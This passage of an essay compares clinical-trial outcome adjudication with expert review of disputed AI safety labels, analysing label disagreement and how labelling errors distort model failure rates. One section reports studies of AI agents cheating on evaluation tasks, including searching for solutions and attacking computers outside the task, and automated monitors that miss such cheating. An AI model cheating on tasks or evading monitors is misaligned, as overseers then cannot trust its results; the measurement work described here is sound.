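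An estimate is also fragile when events are rare. In POINT, the site doctors and the reviewers both counted 23 patients on clopidogrel who had a major haemorrhage. In the placebo group, the site doctors counted 9 and the reviewers 10, and that one patient changed the hazard ratio from 2.58 to 2.32. Although the totals were similar, the two sides agreed on only 77.5 percent of these events. Agreement was lowest, at 58 percent, for deaths from blocked blood vessels, partly because the site doctors' form had no box for such deaths, a problem that would have been cheaper to fix with a better form than with a committee.

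Some shifts are larger than any in the table. In a stroke trial across nine European countries, reviewers disagreed with local staff on 25.8 percent of disability scores. For metoclopramide, one of the trial's three drugs, the odds ratio was 0.73 with the local scores and 0.84 with the reviewers' scores, although *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports no clear effect with either. The ENOS report also cites an orthopaedic trial in which reviewers confirmed only 58 percent of patient-reported strokes, and the trial's interpretation depended on that correction. In the heart failure trial PARAGON-HF, a borderline result became positive with the site doctors' labels, according to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*.

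### How far to trust an average of 1

The average ratio could be 1 even if committees moved the results of individual trials a long way in opposite directions. Cochrane's reviewers checked for this and found no more variation between trials than chance would produce. The pooled stroke trials also passed such a check, but it was probably a weak one. REVASCAT, the fifteenth trial in that study, had a ratio of 0.87 with an interval from 0.43 to 1.79. That interval results from treating the two estimates as if they came from different patients, but they came from the same patients and mostly the same labels. If the other trials' intervals were calculated in the same way, they are too wide, and committees could have shifted several results noticeably without the check detecting it. Intervals that are too wide also make the pooled average look less certain than it is, so correcting them would strengthen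 that part of the sceptics' case.

Missing trials are a bigger worry. Fifteen stroke trials supplied enough data, but another 74 that might have qualified did not, and Cochrane's reviewers had to leave out 11 trials for a similar reason. Godolphin and colleagues describe the 15 as mostly high-quality studies with objective outcomes, and Hata and colleagues call ADVANCE's sites centres of excellence. A committee has little to correct in trials like these, so the averages may understate how much it would correct where the first labels are poor.

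The team that wrote the 2022 review also wrote half of the 12 stroke studies, including the cost study and the ENOS report, and acknowledges that its beliefs may have influenced the findings. This is less of a concern because other teams analysed ADVANCE, POINT and ASCEND and reached similar conclusions.

The comparison may also underestimate what committees contribute. ADVANCE's committee knew what the site doctor had diagnosed, which would tend to pull its rulings towards the original label. The site doctors presumably knew that specialists would check their work. If this made them more careful, part of the committee's benefit is already in the site doctors' labels, and dividing one estimate by the other can't reveal it. To measure that benefit, trial investigators would have to tell some randomly chosen sites that nobody would review their reports.

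### The saving in AI labelling

A conversation is much cheaper to review than a stroke, because nobody has to collect scans from a hospital or remove the treatment's name from the notes. If an expert earns £50 an hour, close to what most of the stroke trials' reviewers earned, and needs ten minutes for each conversation, a review costs a little over £8. Reviewing all 2,000 conversations in a test would cost about £16,700, and reviewing only the 200 on which labellers disagreed about £1,700. If the expert overturned half of those labels, each change would cost about £17, less than a hundredth of the average in the stroke trials.

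At these invented but plausible prices, a team saves very little by skipping expert review of its contested labels. The saving is larger for a big dataset. On the same assumptions, expert review of all 60,000 replies that GPT-4o labelled in the South Asian benchmark would cost about £500,000, and review of the 3,000 that people also labelled would cost £25,000. Specialists in weapons chemistry may charge far more than £50 an hour or be unavailable at any price, so a team may need to ration their hours even when it can afford them.

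The medical evidence supports skipping expert review mainly when a team is comparing the safety of two models and its labellers are blinded. It gives less support when the team publishes a single failure rate. In ASCEND, review lowered the share of patients with a serious event from 10.3 to 9.1 percent but hardly changed the estimated effect of aspirin. Blinding is also less complete for AI labels, because a model's style is visible in every reply, whereas a stroke usually looks the same whichever pill the patient took. A labeller may, for example, judge a model more leniently if it apologises more.

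A team could spend the money it saves by skipping expert review on more conversations. Harper and colleagues estimated a similar tradeoff for the ASCEND trial. Hospital and death records alone, without questionnaires or reviewers, showed an estimated 9 percent reduction in risk with aspirin instead of 12 percent, but they missed 28 percent of the events. The trial would have needed about 3,500 more participants to make up for the lost statistical power.

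Testing more conversations reduces sampling error, but it doesn't settle whether a contested reply counts as a failure. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the sampling error in the earlier test of 200 conversations is about 3 percentage points either way, and with 2,000 conversations it would fall to about 1. If the same share of replies were contested, the published rate could still be anywhere from 5 to 9 percent, depending on the rulings.

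## The case that a final ruling hides real disagreement

If an expert rules on the eight contested replies in the test of 200 conversations, the team can publish one failure rate instead of a range from 5 to 9 percent. Some researchers think the team should publish the range. In their view, when competent people label the same reply differently, their disagreement is evidence about how hard the reply is to judge, or how far people's standards differ, and a ruling discards that evidence.

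### From noise to human label variation

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued for this view in 2015 with a method called CrowdTruth, which treats the spread of labels on an item as a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grouped their work with many related studies under the term "human label variation", which means differences between labels that are all plausible. The term excludes mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one side can be right. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and the other person answers that he's just mad at his agent. A labeller could reasonably mark that answer as a yes or a no. Plank asked researchers to publish every labeller's answer, at least for part of a dataset, and to stop scoring models only against a single correct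 answer.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbot safety. It used 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and 123 people in the United States rated all of them for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The dataset keeps each person's ratings along with their age group, gender and ethnicity. It also includes a trust-and-safety expert's label for each conversation, so anyone can compare one expert's ruling with the spread of opinion. A team that wants to preserve disagreement still has to decide which labels are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

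Most teams use only three to five raters for each conversation, so the label depends heavily on who they are. Suppose 30 percent of all suitable raters would call a reply unsafe. A majority of three raters picked at random would call it unsafe about 22 percent of the time. With 104 raters, the majority would almost certainly call it safe, and the team would also see that a large minority disagreed.

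Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further than the earlier work. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and they argue that datasets should preserve variation because it reflects people's differing values, whether or not it makes a model more accurate. They focus mainly on preference data, where people choose the better of two replies and developers train models on the choices. Research they cite found that labellers disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples in two such datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain error. Error may well account for a larger share of disagreements over safety labels, because applying a safety rule leaves less room for taste than choosing between replies.

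Data can help determine whether a set of labels reflects one truth or several. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a test of whether labellers behave as if they were all measuring the same thing with some error, or as if each had a stable answer of their own. A team can reasonably combine labels in the first case, but in the second it would do better to model each labeller separately or keep the full distribution of labels.

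### How far clinicians agree on sensitive conversations

Conversations about suicide and mental illness are a hard test of whether experts agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to people with severe symptoms, thoughts of suicide or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say which topics had the higher agreement or how many clinicians rated each response. It compares the work to HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, but gives no figure for physicians' agreement there.

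Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician rated half the responses undesired, 71 to 77 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each rated 30 percent undesired, kappa would be 0.31 to 0.45. The clinicians still found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, so experts can disagree about many individual responses and still produce a usable comparison between models.

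*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely why experts disagree. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 replies from four models to invented users. They scored eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of a chatbot) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor agreement.

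The ICC may be low partly because most replies were about equally good, which can lower an ICC even when the raters are fairly close to one another. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from the average of the three. By topic, this distance ranged from 0.461 points for replies about ADHD to 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.602 for hallucinations. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was slightly higher for hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (0.137 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.024 to 0.256), though small on a five-point scale.

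The disagreement over boundaries was much larger. Expert A's scores averaged 3.8 and Expert C's 2.1. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2, which is too consistent to be a series of mistakes, so C must have been applying a standard that A didn't share.

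Jafari and colleagues trace the ratings to three schools of clinical thought. A looked first for direct harm, B asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. That account fits the boundary scores better than the harm scores. The researchers say that 5 is the best score on every scale, yet they interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 really was best, C saw less danger, which would be odd for the strictest of the three. Each school also had only one representative, who explained it after rating everything, so the study can't distinguish the influence of a school from one psychiatrist's habits.

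Other recent studies, using different raters and scales, also found limited agreement. In *SAFE-Teen*, three clinicians reached an alpha of 0.55 and disagreed largely about whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation at all. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning single chatbot turns were, and two clinicians' ratings of the same turn correlated at 0.41. An automated judge's ratings correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49. The judge may simply be closer to the clinicians' average opinion or less erratic than any one of them, so the higher correlation doesn't mean it is more correct than they are.

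The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a suicide-risk benchmark for which 15 clinicians rated an early set of simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings 48 percent of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk, and 36 percent on whether it had acted appropriately. Two of the four possible ratings were merged, so people choosing among the resulting three at random, with equal probability, would match 33 percent of the time.

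The size of a disagreement can suggest its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates disagreements between neighbouring categories, which usually reflect an unclear boundary, from those between distant ones. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a later test of the VERA-MH benchmark, clinicians disagreed 229 times. The most common disagreement, at 27.5 percent, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Those ratings are too far apart for an unclear boundary to explain the difference. One clinician may have noticed something the other missed, or they may have wanted opposite things from the chatbot, but we can't determine which from the labels alone.

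### Whether discussion brings experts together

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help. They argue that the psychiatrists had already trained together, that longer discussion might produce conformity rather than better judgement, and that a ruling would require somebody to give up a clinical philosophy. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But the psychiatrists never discussed their final ratings, so the study didn't test whether adjudication would help.

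Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested discussion on a question that no independent test can settle: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals on their own, then split into pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion. This addresses much of the worry about conformity, because two people who merely give in to each other won't agree more with outsiders.

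Discussion alone didn't help. Researchers agreed with the outside pair 53 percent of the time before it and 49 percent after, where chance would give 50 percent. Agreement was higher for strongly confident preferences, at 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after. That improvement could easily be chance, since the 68 percent comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues also found that averaging the two discussion partners' scores, without using what they said to each other, was no better than relying on a single confident researcher.

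For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The team estimated that other researchers agreed on 77 percent of these pairs. In many cases no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from two people, which it could do for 85 pairs. Agreement was 83 percent in the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both.

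Both figures apply only to cases the team chose because they looked clear. After discussion, only 65 of the 353 available comparisons counted as confident, and agreement on the full set was no better than chance. An expert could have ruled on the discarded pairs too, but another researcher would have been about as likely to reject the ruling as to accept it. Baig and colleagues got more dependable labels mainly by leaving out the cases on which people disagreed.

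### Four sources of a contested label

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table groups these causes under four sources of disagreement that apply to safety labels too.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Slip |
| Both found the proposal confusing | 6% | Unclear item or rubric |
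| It was unclear how well a proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Unclear item or rubric |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Missing context |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a method would generalise | 23% | Values or professional outlook |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Values or professional outlook |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclassified |

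About 37 percent of the disagreements came from misreading, confusion or missing knowledge, which discussion can often clear up. Another 44 percent came from differences in outlook or values. Later experiments might settle some differences in expectations, but they can't show how much novelty should count.

A slip, such as skimming past the court order in the third message, is the easiest source of disagreement for a reviewer to deal with, because a ruling makes the label more accurate. A team can find slips by asking the same person to label the conversation again some weeks later without seeing the earlier label. A careless mistake will often disappear, whereas a labeller applying a firm standard should give the same answer. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each reply only once, so they can't say how much of the low agreement came from psychiatrists being inconsistent with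 themselves. Repeat labelling can miss a slip if the labeller remembers the first answer or skims the same passage again, so it helps to ask which sentence decided the label.

When the rubric is unclear, two careful labellers can understand a conversation correctly and still apply different tests. An expert's ruling settles that conversation, but later labellers will face the same question unless someone writes the answer into the rubric. The team can ask both labellers to state the rule they used, rewrite the rubric, and give the same conversations to new labellers. If the disagreement shrinks, the old wording was at fault. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) mentions a Swahili political hate speech dataset whose kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling. Labellers who stay for several rounds may also learn one another's habits, so new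 labellers are a better test of the wording. Such checks are rare outside English. The same review found that few datasets report agreement for each language, and that the reported figures are often poor.

A multilingual survey shows how hard it can be to tell a bad item from an unclear rubric. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, asked people with professional safety experience to check the labels on prompts in 11 languages, and collected 600 judgements. The raters accepted 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "benign" ones. They rejected 19 percent of the "benign" labels, were unsure about 12 percent and skipped the rest.

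A language model made the benign prompts by replacing the words that made harmful prompts harmful with harmless ones. Some of the new prompts still asked for something dangerous. In other cases, raters saw harmful intent in a softened or fictional scenario, although the instructions told them that calling something fictional doesn't settle the label either way. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the disputes come from both errors in the samples and different readings of the rubric, and that the disputed items still need adjudication.

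Raters accepted 79 of 80 labels in English and 79 of 80 in German, but only 311 of 440, or 71 percent, in the other nine languages. Faulty translation or generation could explain the gap, but so could a few strict raters, since each language had only one or two. In Ukrainian, for example, the two raters gave the same answer on 27 of 40 prompts.

A one-word ruling would not show Neuwinger's team why an expert changed a label. A change from "benign" to "harmful" looks the same whether the generator produced a dangerous prompt or the expert took a stricter view of fiction. The team would need to improve the generator in the first case and clarify the rubric in the second, so it needs the expert's reason as well as the label. These mistakes also affect published results, because a model that refuses a harmful prompt mislabelled as benign is scored as overcautious. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge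 that their figures may overstate how overcautious models are.

The man whose girlfriend had moved out never said whether he meant his relationship or his life, so the problem in his case is missing context. A ruling records an expert's guess when it should record that nobody knows. A team can detect missing context by asking each labeller what fact would change the label. If both name the same fact, the team can look for it in the rest of the conversation and have them label again. OpenAI points out that signs of risk can be spread across several messages and become clear only over time, so a labeller who sees one exchange may lack evidence that the company has. Often, though, nobody has the evidence. Expert B told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. The team can at least address part of this problem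 by describing in the rubric the user that everyone should imagine.

The last source of disagreement is a difference in values or professional outlook. The expert who makes the ruling then chooses a side, and an expert who rules on many conversations will apply the same standard throughout the reference labels. A team should suspect this source when labels stay the same on a second reading, a clearer rubric and fuller context don't make them agree, and the labellers' reasons appeal to different goals. Another sign is a consistent difference in one direction, as when Expert A gave a higher score than Expert C in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. But this could also mean that one person applies the whole scale more strictly, so the labellers' reasons still matter. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, which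 avoids relying on explanations constructed afterwards.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

The most direct alternative to a ruling is to keep the distribution of labels. Suppose ten people label each of the eight contested replies in the test of 200, and each reply gets three unsafe labels. A majority vote would count none of the eight as failures and give a failure rate of 5.0 percent. If each reply counts as three tenths of a failure, the eight add 2.4 to the ten agreed failures and the rate is 6.2 percent. That is the share of replies we would expect a typical labeller to call unsafe, not the share that would hurt somebody.

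A distribution also changes how a team scores an automated judge. Plank describes several measures, including cross-entropy, which penalises a judge for giving a low probability to labels that people chose. If *p* is the share of labellers who called a reply unsafe, and *q* is the probability of "unsafe" according to the judge, then:

cross-entropy = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Suppose labellers split evenly on whether a reply is unsafe. Under cross-entropy, where lower scores are better, a judge that gives a 50 percent probability of "unsafe" scores 0.69, and one that gives 90 percent scores 1.20. If the team had kept only an expert's ruling that the reply was unsafe, the target probability would be 1, and the same judges would score 0.69 and 0.11. The overconfident judge would then look much better. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where models get the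 same reward for a decisive choice whether people mostly agreed or were divided.

A team can also report results separately for each group of raters. A chatbot company would learn more from two boundary scores, 3.8 under Expert A's standard and 2.1 under Expert C's, than from an average of about 3 that neither expert endorsed. But a single expert is a weak basis for a published score. DICES has 13 to 25 raters in each ethnic group, and with only 13 raters, the share who call a given conversation unsafe can easily be off by 25 percentage points. Averaging over many conversations makes group results steadier, but they may still depend on the statistic. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure of agreement, while white raters did on two others.

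The third option is to mark an item as undecided. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's labelling scheme for South Asian languages has an "ambiguous" category with space to give a reason. They suggest that many differences between GPT-4o and the human labellers came from borderline cases, since kappa rose when they gave partial credit for near misses. But it rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, so near misses may explain less of the disagreement than they suggest.

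Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, also lets items stay unresolved, and splits the single pass-or-fail label into separate judgements, such as whether the model completed the task, followed the policy or created a visible risk. This can show where labellers disagree. Both labellers of the breakup conversation could agree that the reply contained no crisis number and differ only on whether the man might be suicidal. Reynolds tried the scheme on just 18 test items and wrote all the labels alone, so we don't yet know whether independent labellers would agree more on the separate judgements than on a single label.

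Undecided replies must still appear in the published result. If the team drops all eight, the failure rate is 10 out of 192, or 5.2 percent, which looks as settled as any other number but leaves out the replies that people find hardest to judge. A reader would learn more if the team published the 5.2 percent with the number of undecided replies and the range from 5 to 9 percent.

### The reply that somebody has to decide

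Defenders of adjudication can respond that when a user asks how to take a drug, a chatbot has to answer or refuse, and its developer has to train it to do one or the other. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision, and compare them to a court, which issues one binding ruling but also publishes dissenting opinions that later judges can use. An AI team could likewise record the final label along with the labels and reasons it overruled.

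A defender can also say that a written policy makes one answer correct by stipulation. If the policy forbids a chatbot to calculate a personal dose of a prescription drug, a reply that calculates one is a violation, whatever a labeller thinks of the policy. This works well when the rule refers to something anyone can see in the text. Expert A and Expert C may never agree on whether a chatbot should have to say that it's an AI, but they would seldom disagree on whether it did. A company could settle most of their dispute over boundaries with one sentence in the rubric, and would then need no expert to rule on the 360 replies one by one.

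A written policy helps less when labellers have to judge whether it applies. If a rule requires a crisis number whenever the user may be suicidal, a labeller still has to decide whether a particular user may be suicidal. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* had written criteria and still differed over when to use them. The annotators for *BabelSafe* had the relevant rule beside each item, yet they matched the dataset's labels less often on model responses than on simple queries. The benchmark's designers had deliberately placed those responses close to the policy's borders. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the dataset's labels, which a language model wrote. But the results give no reason to think that a written rule removes disagreement in difficult cases.

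A chatbot also has more options than answering or refusing. It could ask the man what he means, which a labeller reading the conversation later can't do. Jafari and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal for more caution or human review, and in this case caution might mean adding a crisis number to a kind reply. They also warn that a chatbot that hands people over to emergency services too readily may cut off users who have little other support. A developer has to weigh those harms, and a record of how experts divided would help more than the single label "unsafe".

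A developer can train its chatbot to follow one policy and still publish how many qualified people would have judged the replies differently. Otherwise, a low failure rate shows only that the model follows the policy. OpenAI reports both kinds of result for difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In its automated tests, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's written standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians separately judged that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Because the two comparisons use different older models, they can't show how closely the written standards match clinical opinion. OpenAI could find out by asking clinicians to rate the same replies without seeing the standards. If most of them objected to replies that had passed, the company would have a reason to change its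 policy, one it could not have found in labels that merely apply that policy.

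## When labelling errors distort a measured result

Some contested labels have no single right answer, but under a clear policy many do, and labellers get some of those wrong. In the heart and stroke trials, committees changed hundreds of labels, but the estimated effects hardly moved. An AI team can't assume its results would be as stable, because that depends mostly on how rare the failures are and whether labelling errors equally affect the two models being compared.

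### How errors enter a failure rate

Suppose a labeller reads 10,000 conversations with a model that fails in 80 of them, a true rate of 0.8 percent. Her sensitivity is 90 percent, so she catches 72 of the 80 failures. Her specificity is 99 percent, so she also marks 1 percent of the 9,920 safe conversations as unsafe, which adds about 99 false alarms. The team counts 171 failures and publishes a rate of 1.71 percent, more than twice the true rate.

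The same sum works for any model:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the real failures that the labeller catches, and the second is her false alarms. If she then labels 10,000 conversations with a second model that fails in 8 percent of them, she catches 720 of the 800 failures and raises 92 false alarms, for a measured rate of 8.12 percent. The second model fails ten times as often as the first, but its measured failure rate is only 4.7 times as high.

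| The labeller's errors | First model | Second model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 8.00% | 10 |
| Misses 10% of failures | 0.72% | 7.20% | 10 |
| False alarms on 1% of safe conversations | 1.79% | 8.92% | 5.0 |
| Both | 1.71% | 8.12% | 4.7 |

If she is equally likely to miss a failure in either model, her misses lower both failure rates but don't change their ratio. Her false alarms distort the ratio because they add nearly the same number to each model's count, which more than doubles the first model's count but raises the second's by only about an eighth. Training her to catch every failure would raise the ratio only from 4.7 to 5.0, while removing her false alarms would restore it to 10. When failures are rare, a team comparing models should therefore use its experts to remove false alarms first.

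The difference between the two rates holds up better than the ratio. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

In the example, the measured gap is 0.89 × 7.2, or 6.4 percentage points instead of 7.2. A team that publishes only a ratio, such as "ten times safer" or "five times safer", is reporting a less reliable figure than the gap.

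A team that knows its labeller's error rates can also run the formula backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This turns 1.71 percent back into 0.8, but only if the team knows the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 safe conversations and finds two false alarms. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. At 0.1 percent the corrected failure rate is 1.8 percent, and at 3.6 percent it is below zero. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the expert would have to recheck about 1,500 safe conversations.

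### Published rates in this range

Rates this low occur in real evaluations. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. These are measured rates, so the true ones could be further apart. If the labels had a hypothetical sensitivity of 90 percent and specificity of 99.5 percent, the true rates would be about 0.3 and 8.4 percent, a ratio of 25 instead of the measured 10.

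The published figures also imply an upper limit on the labeller's false-alarm rate. A labeller who wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest runs would report about 1 percent cheating for a model that never cheated. Chance aside, the false-alarm rate for GPT-6.2 Astra can't have been much above 0.8 percent.

However, chance can also shift a measured rate considerably. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent, so a figure that low may depend on a handful of labels.

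Rechecking only the "unsafe" labels is a way to remove false alarms with little work. In the invented test, 99 of the first model's 171 "unsafe" labels are wrong, as are 92 of the second model's 812. An expert can bring the ratio back to ten by rereading just those 983 conversations out of 20,000. NIST, the US standards agency, did much the same when it searched old evaluation records for cheating. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warned that its search tool may have missed others.

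Britain's AI Security Institute relied more on an automated monitor. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how much it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

The lower bounds may not allow a fair comparison between models, because it is doubtful that the monitor misses the same share of every model's cheating. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that weren't part of the task. A monitor that staff tuned on known examples may be better at catching familiar methods. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have had less evidence for those two models.

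### Why the trial results barely moved

The labeller in the example would only slightly distort the result of a typical clinical trial. Suppose 10 percent of patients on the old treatment have a heart attack and 8 percent on the new one, a ratio of 0.80. With her labels, the rates would be 9.9 and 8.1 percent and the ratio 0.82. Dividing her ratio by a perfect committee's gives about 1.03, which lies inside the interval around Cochrane's pooled average.

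Her false alarms inflate both groups' rates by a similar proportion because their true rates are similar. So the averages close to 1 in the trials may be due as much to the modest effects of most treatments as to the quality of the doctors' labels. They are a poor guide to comparisons between a very safe model and one that fails ten times as often.

In *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials* (2020), Godolphin, Bath and colleagues used simulations to test how much labelling error it takes to obscure a treatment's effect. They simulated a blinded trial with 5,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had an event, and a treatment that lowered the risk by 18 percent. They had to relabel 649 of the 1,000 events as non-events, in the same proportion in both groups, before the result was no longer statistically significant.

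That 64.9 percent mostly reflects how many more events the invented trial had than it needed for a significant result. When only 500 of the 5,000 patients had an event, the result lost significance after 149 events, or 29.8 percent, were missed. In both versions, this happened when about 350 events were left. The simulation also covered only missed events, although Godolphin and colleagues describe the result as a tolerance for random error in general. Like the missed failures in the table above, missed events don't change the ratio. By the formula, false alarms on 5 percent of the patients without an event would have moved the ratio in the first version from 0.82 to 0.85. The trial would still have found a significant benefit, but would have understated its size.

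### Errors that favour one side

In a comparison between groups, error counts as random if it is equally likely in both groups, even if most of the errors go in the same direction. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* describes a stroke trial in which one trained assessor scored every patient's disability and a blinded committee then scored every patient again. The assessor gave a worse score than the committee to 7.2 percent of patients and a better one to 3.4 percent. Because this happened in both treatment groups, the estimated treatment effect didn't change.

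Differential error is much more harmful. Suppose the labeller raises false alarms on 2 percent of the first model's safe conversations, but still on 1 percent of the second's. The first model's measured failure rate rises from 1.71 to 2.70 percent, and the second now appears to fail only 3.0 times as often, rather than the true ten times. If both models had a true failure rate of 0.8 percent, the same difference in false alarms would make the first appear to fail 1.6 times as often as the second. Testing more conversations wouldn't help, because the team would only get a more precise estimate of the wrong ratio.

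When a model seldom fails, raising the labeller's false-alarm rate by one percentage point distorts the ratio more than raising its miss rate by ten. If the labeller missed 20 percent of the second model's failures instead of 10 percent, the ratio would fall only from 4.7 to 4.3.

Godolphin and colleagues also simulated differential error using data from five real stroke trials. They took the committee's labels as correct, then introduced errors favouring the new treatment in an additional 0.1 percent of patients at a time, until the estimated effect differed significantly from the estimate based on the committee's labels. The five trials gave seven results because one analysed three patient groups separately. For the five results with a yes-or-no outcome, a significant difference required errors in 2.1 to 6.0 percent of patients.

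The lowest figure comes from ICSS, which compared stents with surgery for narrowed neck arteries in 1,710 patients. The committee counted 49 fatal or disabling strokes with stents and 52 with surgery. In one simulated run, the counts became 46 and 84. On average across all the runs, about 36 wrong labels were enough to cut the hazard ratio from 0.94, almost no difference, to 0.54, a large apparent benefit for stents. The simulated doctors still agreed with the committee on 97.9 percent of patients, compared with 98.8 percent for the real doctors, so a team that checked its labels only by measuring overall agreement would have seen nothing wrong. Kappa was 0.84 for the simulated doctors and 0.89 for the real ones.

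In that run, 32 of the 35 errors were false strokes in the surgery group. The simulation picked patients at random, and most patients hadn't had a stroke, so an error was far more likely to add a false stroke than to hide a real one. Safety tests have the same imbalance, since most replies are safe.

An AI team can't adopt the range of 2 to 6 percent as its own tolerance for labelling errors, because the share of errors needed to distort a result depends on the size of the trial. The share was smaller in larger trials, which can detect smaller changes. In the two trials that scored disability on a scale, it was 1.9 percent with 3,096 patients and 27.8 percent with 206. The simulation's intervals also seem too wide, for the same reason as in the pooled stroke trials, so even fewer errors could mislead a reader.

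### Assessors who know the treatment

Simulations show what differential error could do, but not how often it happens. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured it in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, an assessor who knew which treatment the patients had received and one who did not judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from the blinded assessors (95 percent interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent.

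The unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, but the difference was larger for the new treatment. They counted 421 failures instead of 649 in the new-treatment group (35 percent fewer) and 563 instead of 686 in the control group (18 percent fewer). In a typical trial, correcting the labels of about 3 percent of patients would have removed this bias in favour of the new treatment. That percentage is within the range that Godolphin and colleagues found by simulation.

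This is a much larger effect than Cochrane's reviewers found for endpoint committees. The way the trials collected their second set of labels may explain part of the difference. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded committees that review doctors' verdicts, because such committees often know the doctor's diagnosis or see only the events the doctor reported. In their 21 trials, the blinded assessors judged nearly all the patients afresh, so they were less likely to repeat the other assessors' bias.

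The outcomes, which included the depth of facial wrinkles, the fullness of lips and the severity of chest pain, were also more subjective than heart attacks and strokes. The bias was larger for clearly subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), though that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). Judging whether a chatbot's reply was cautious enough is probably more like rating these outcomes than diagnosing a stroke.

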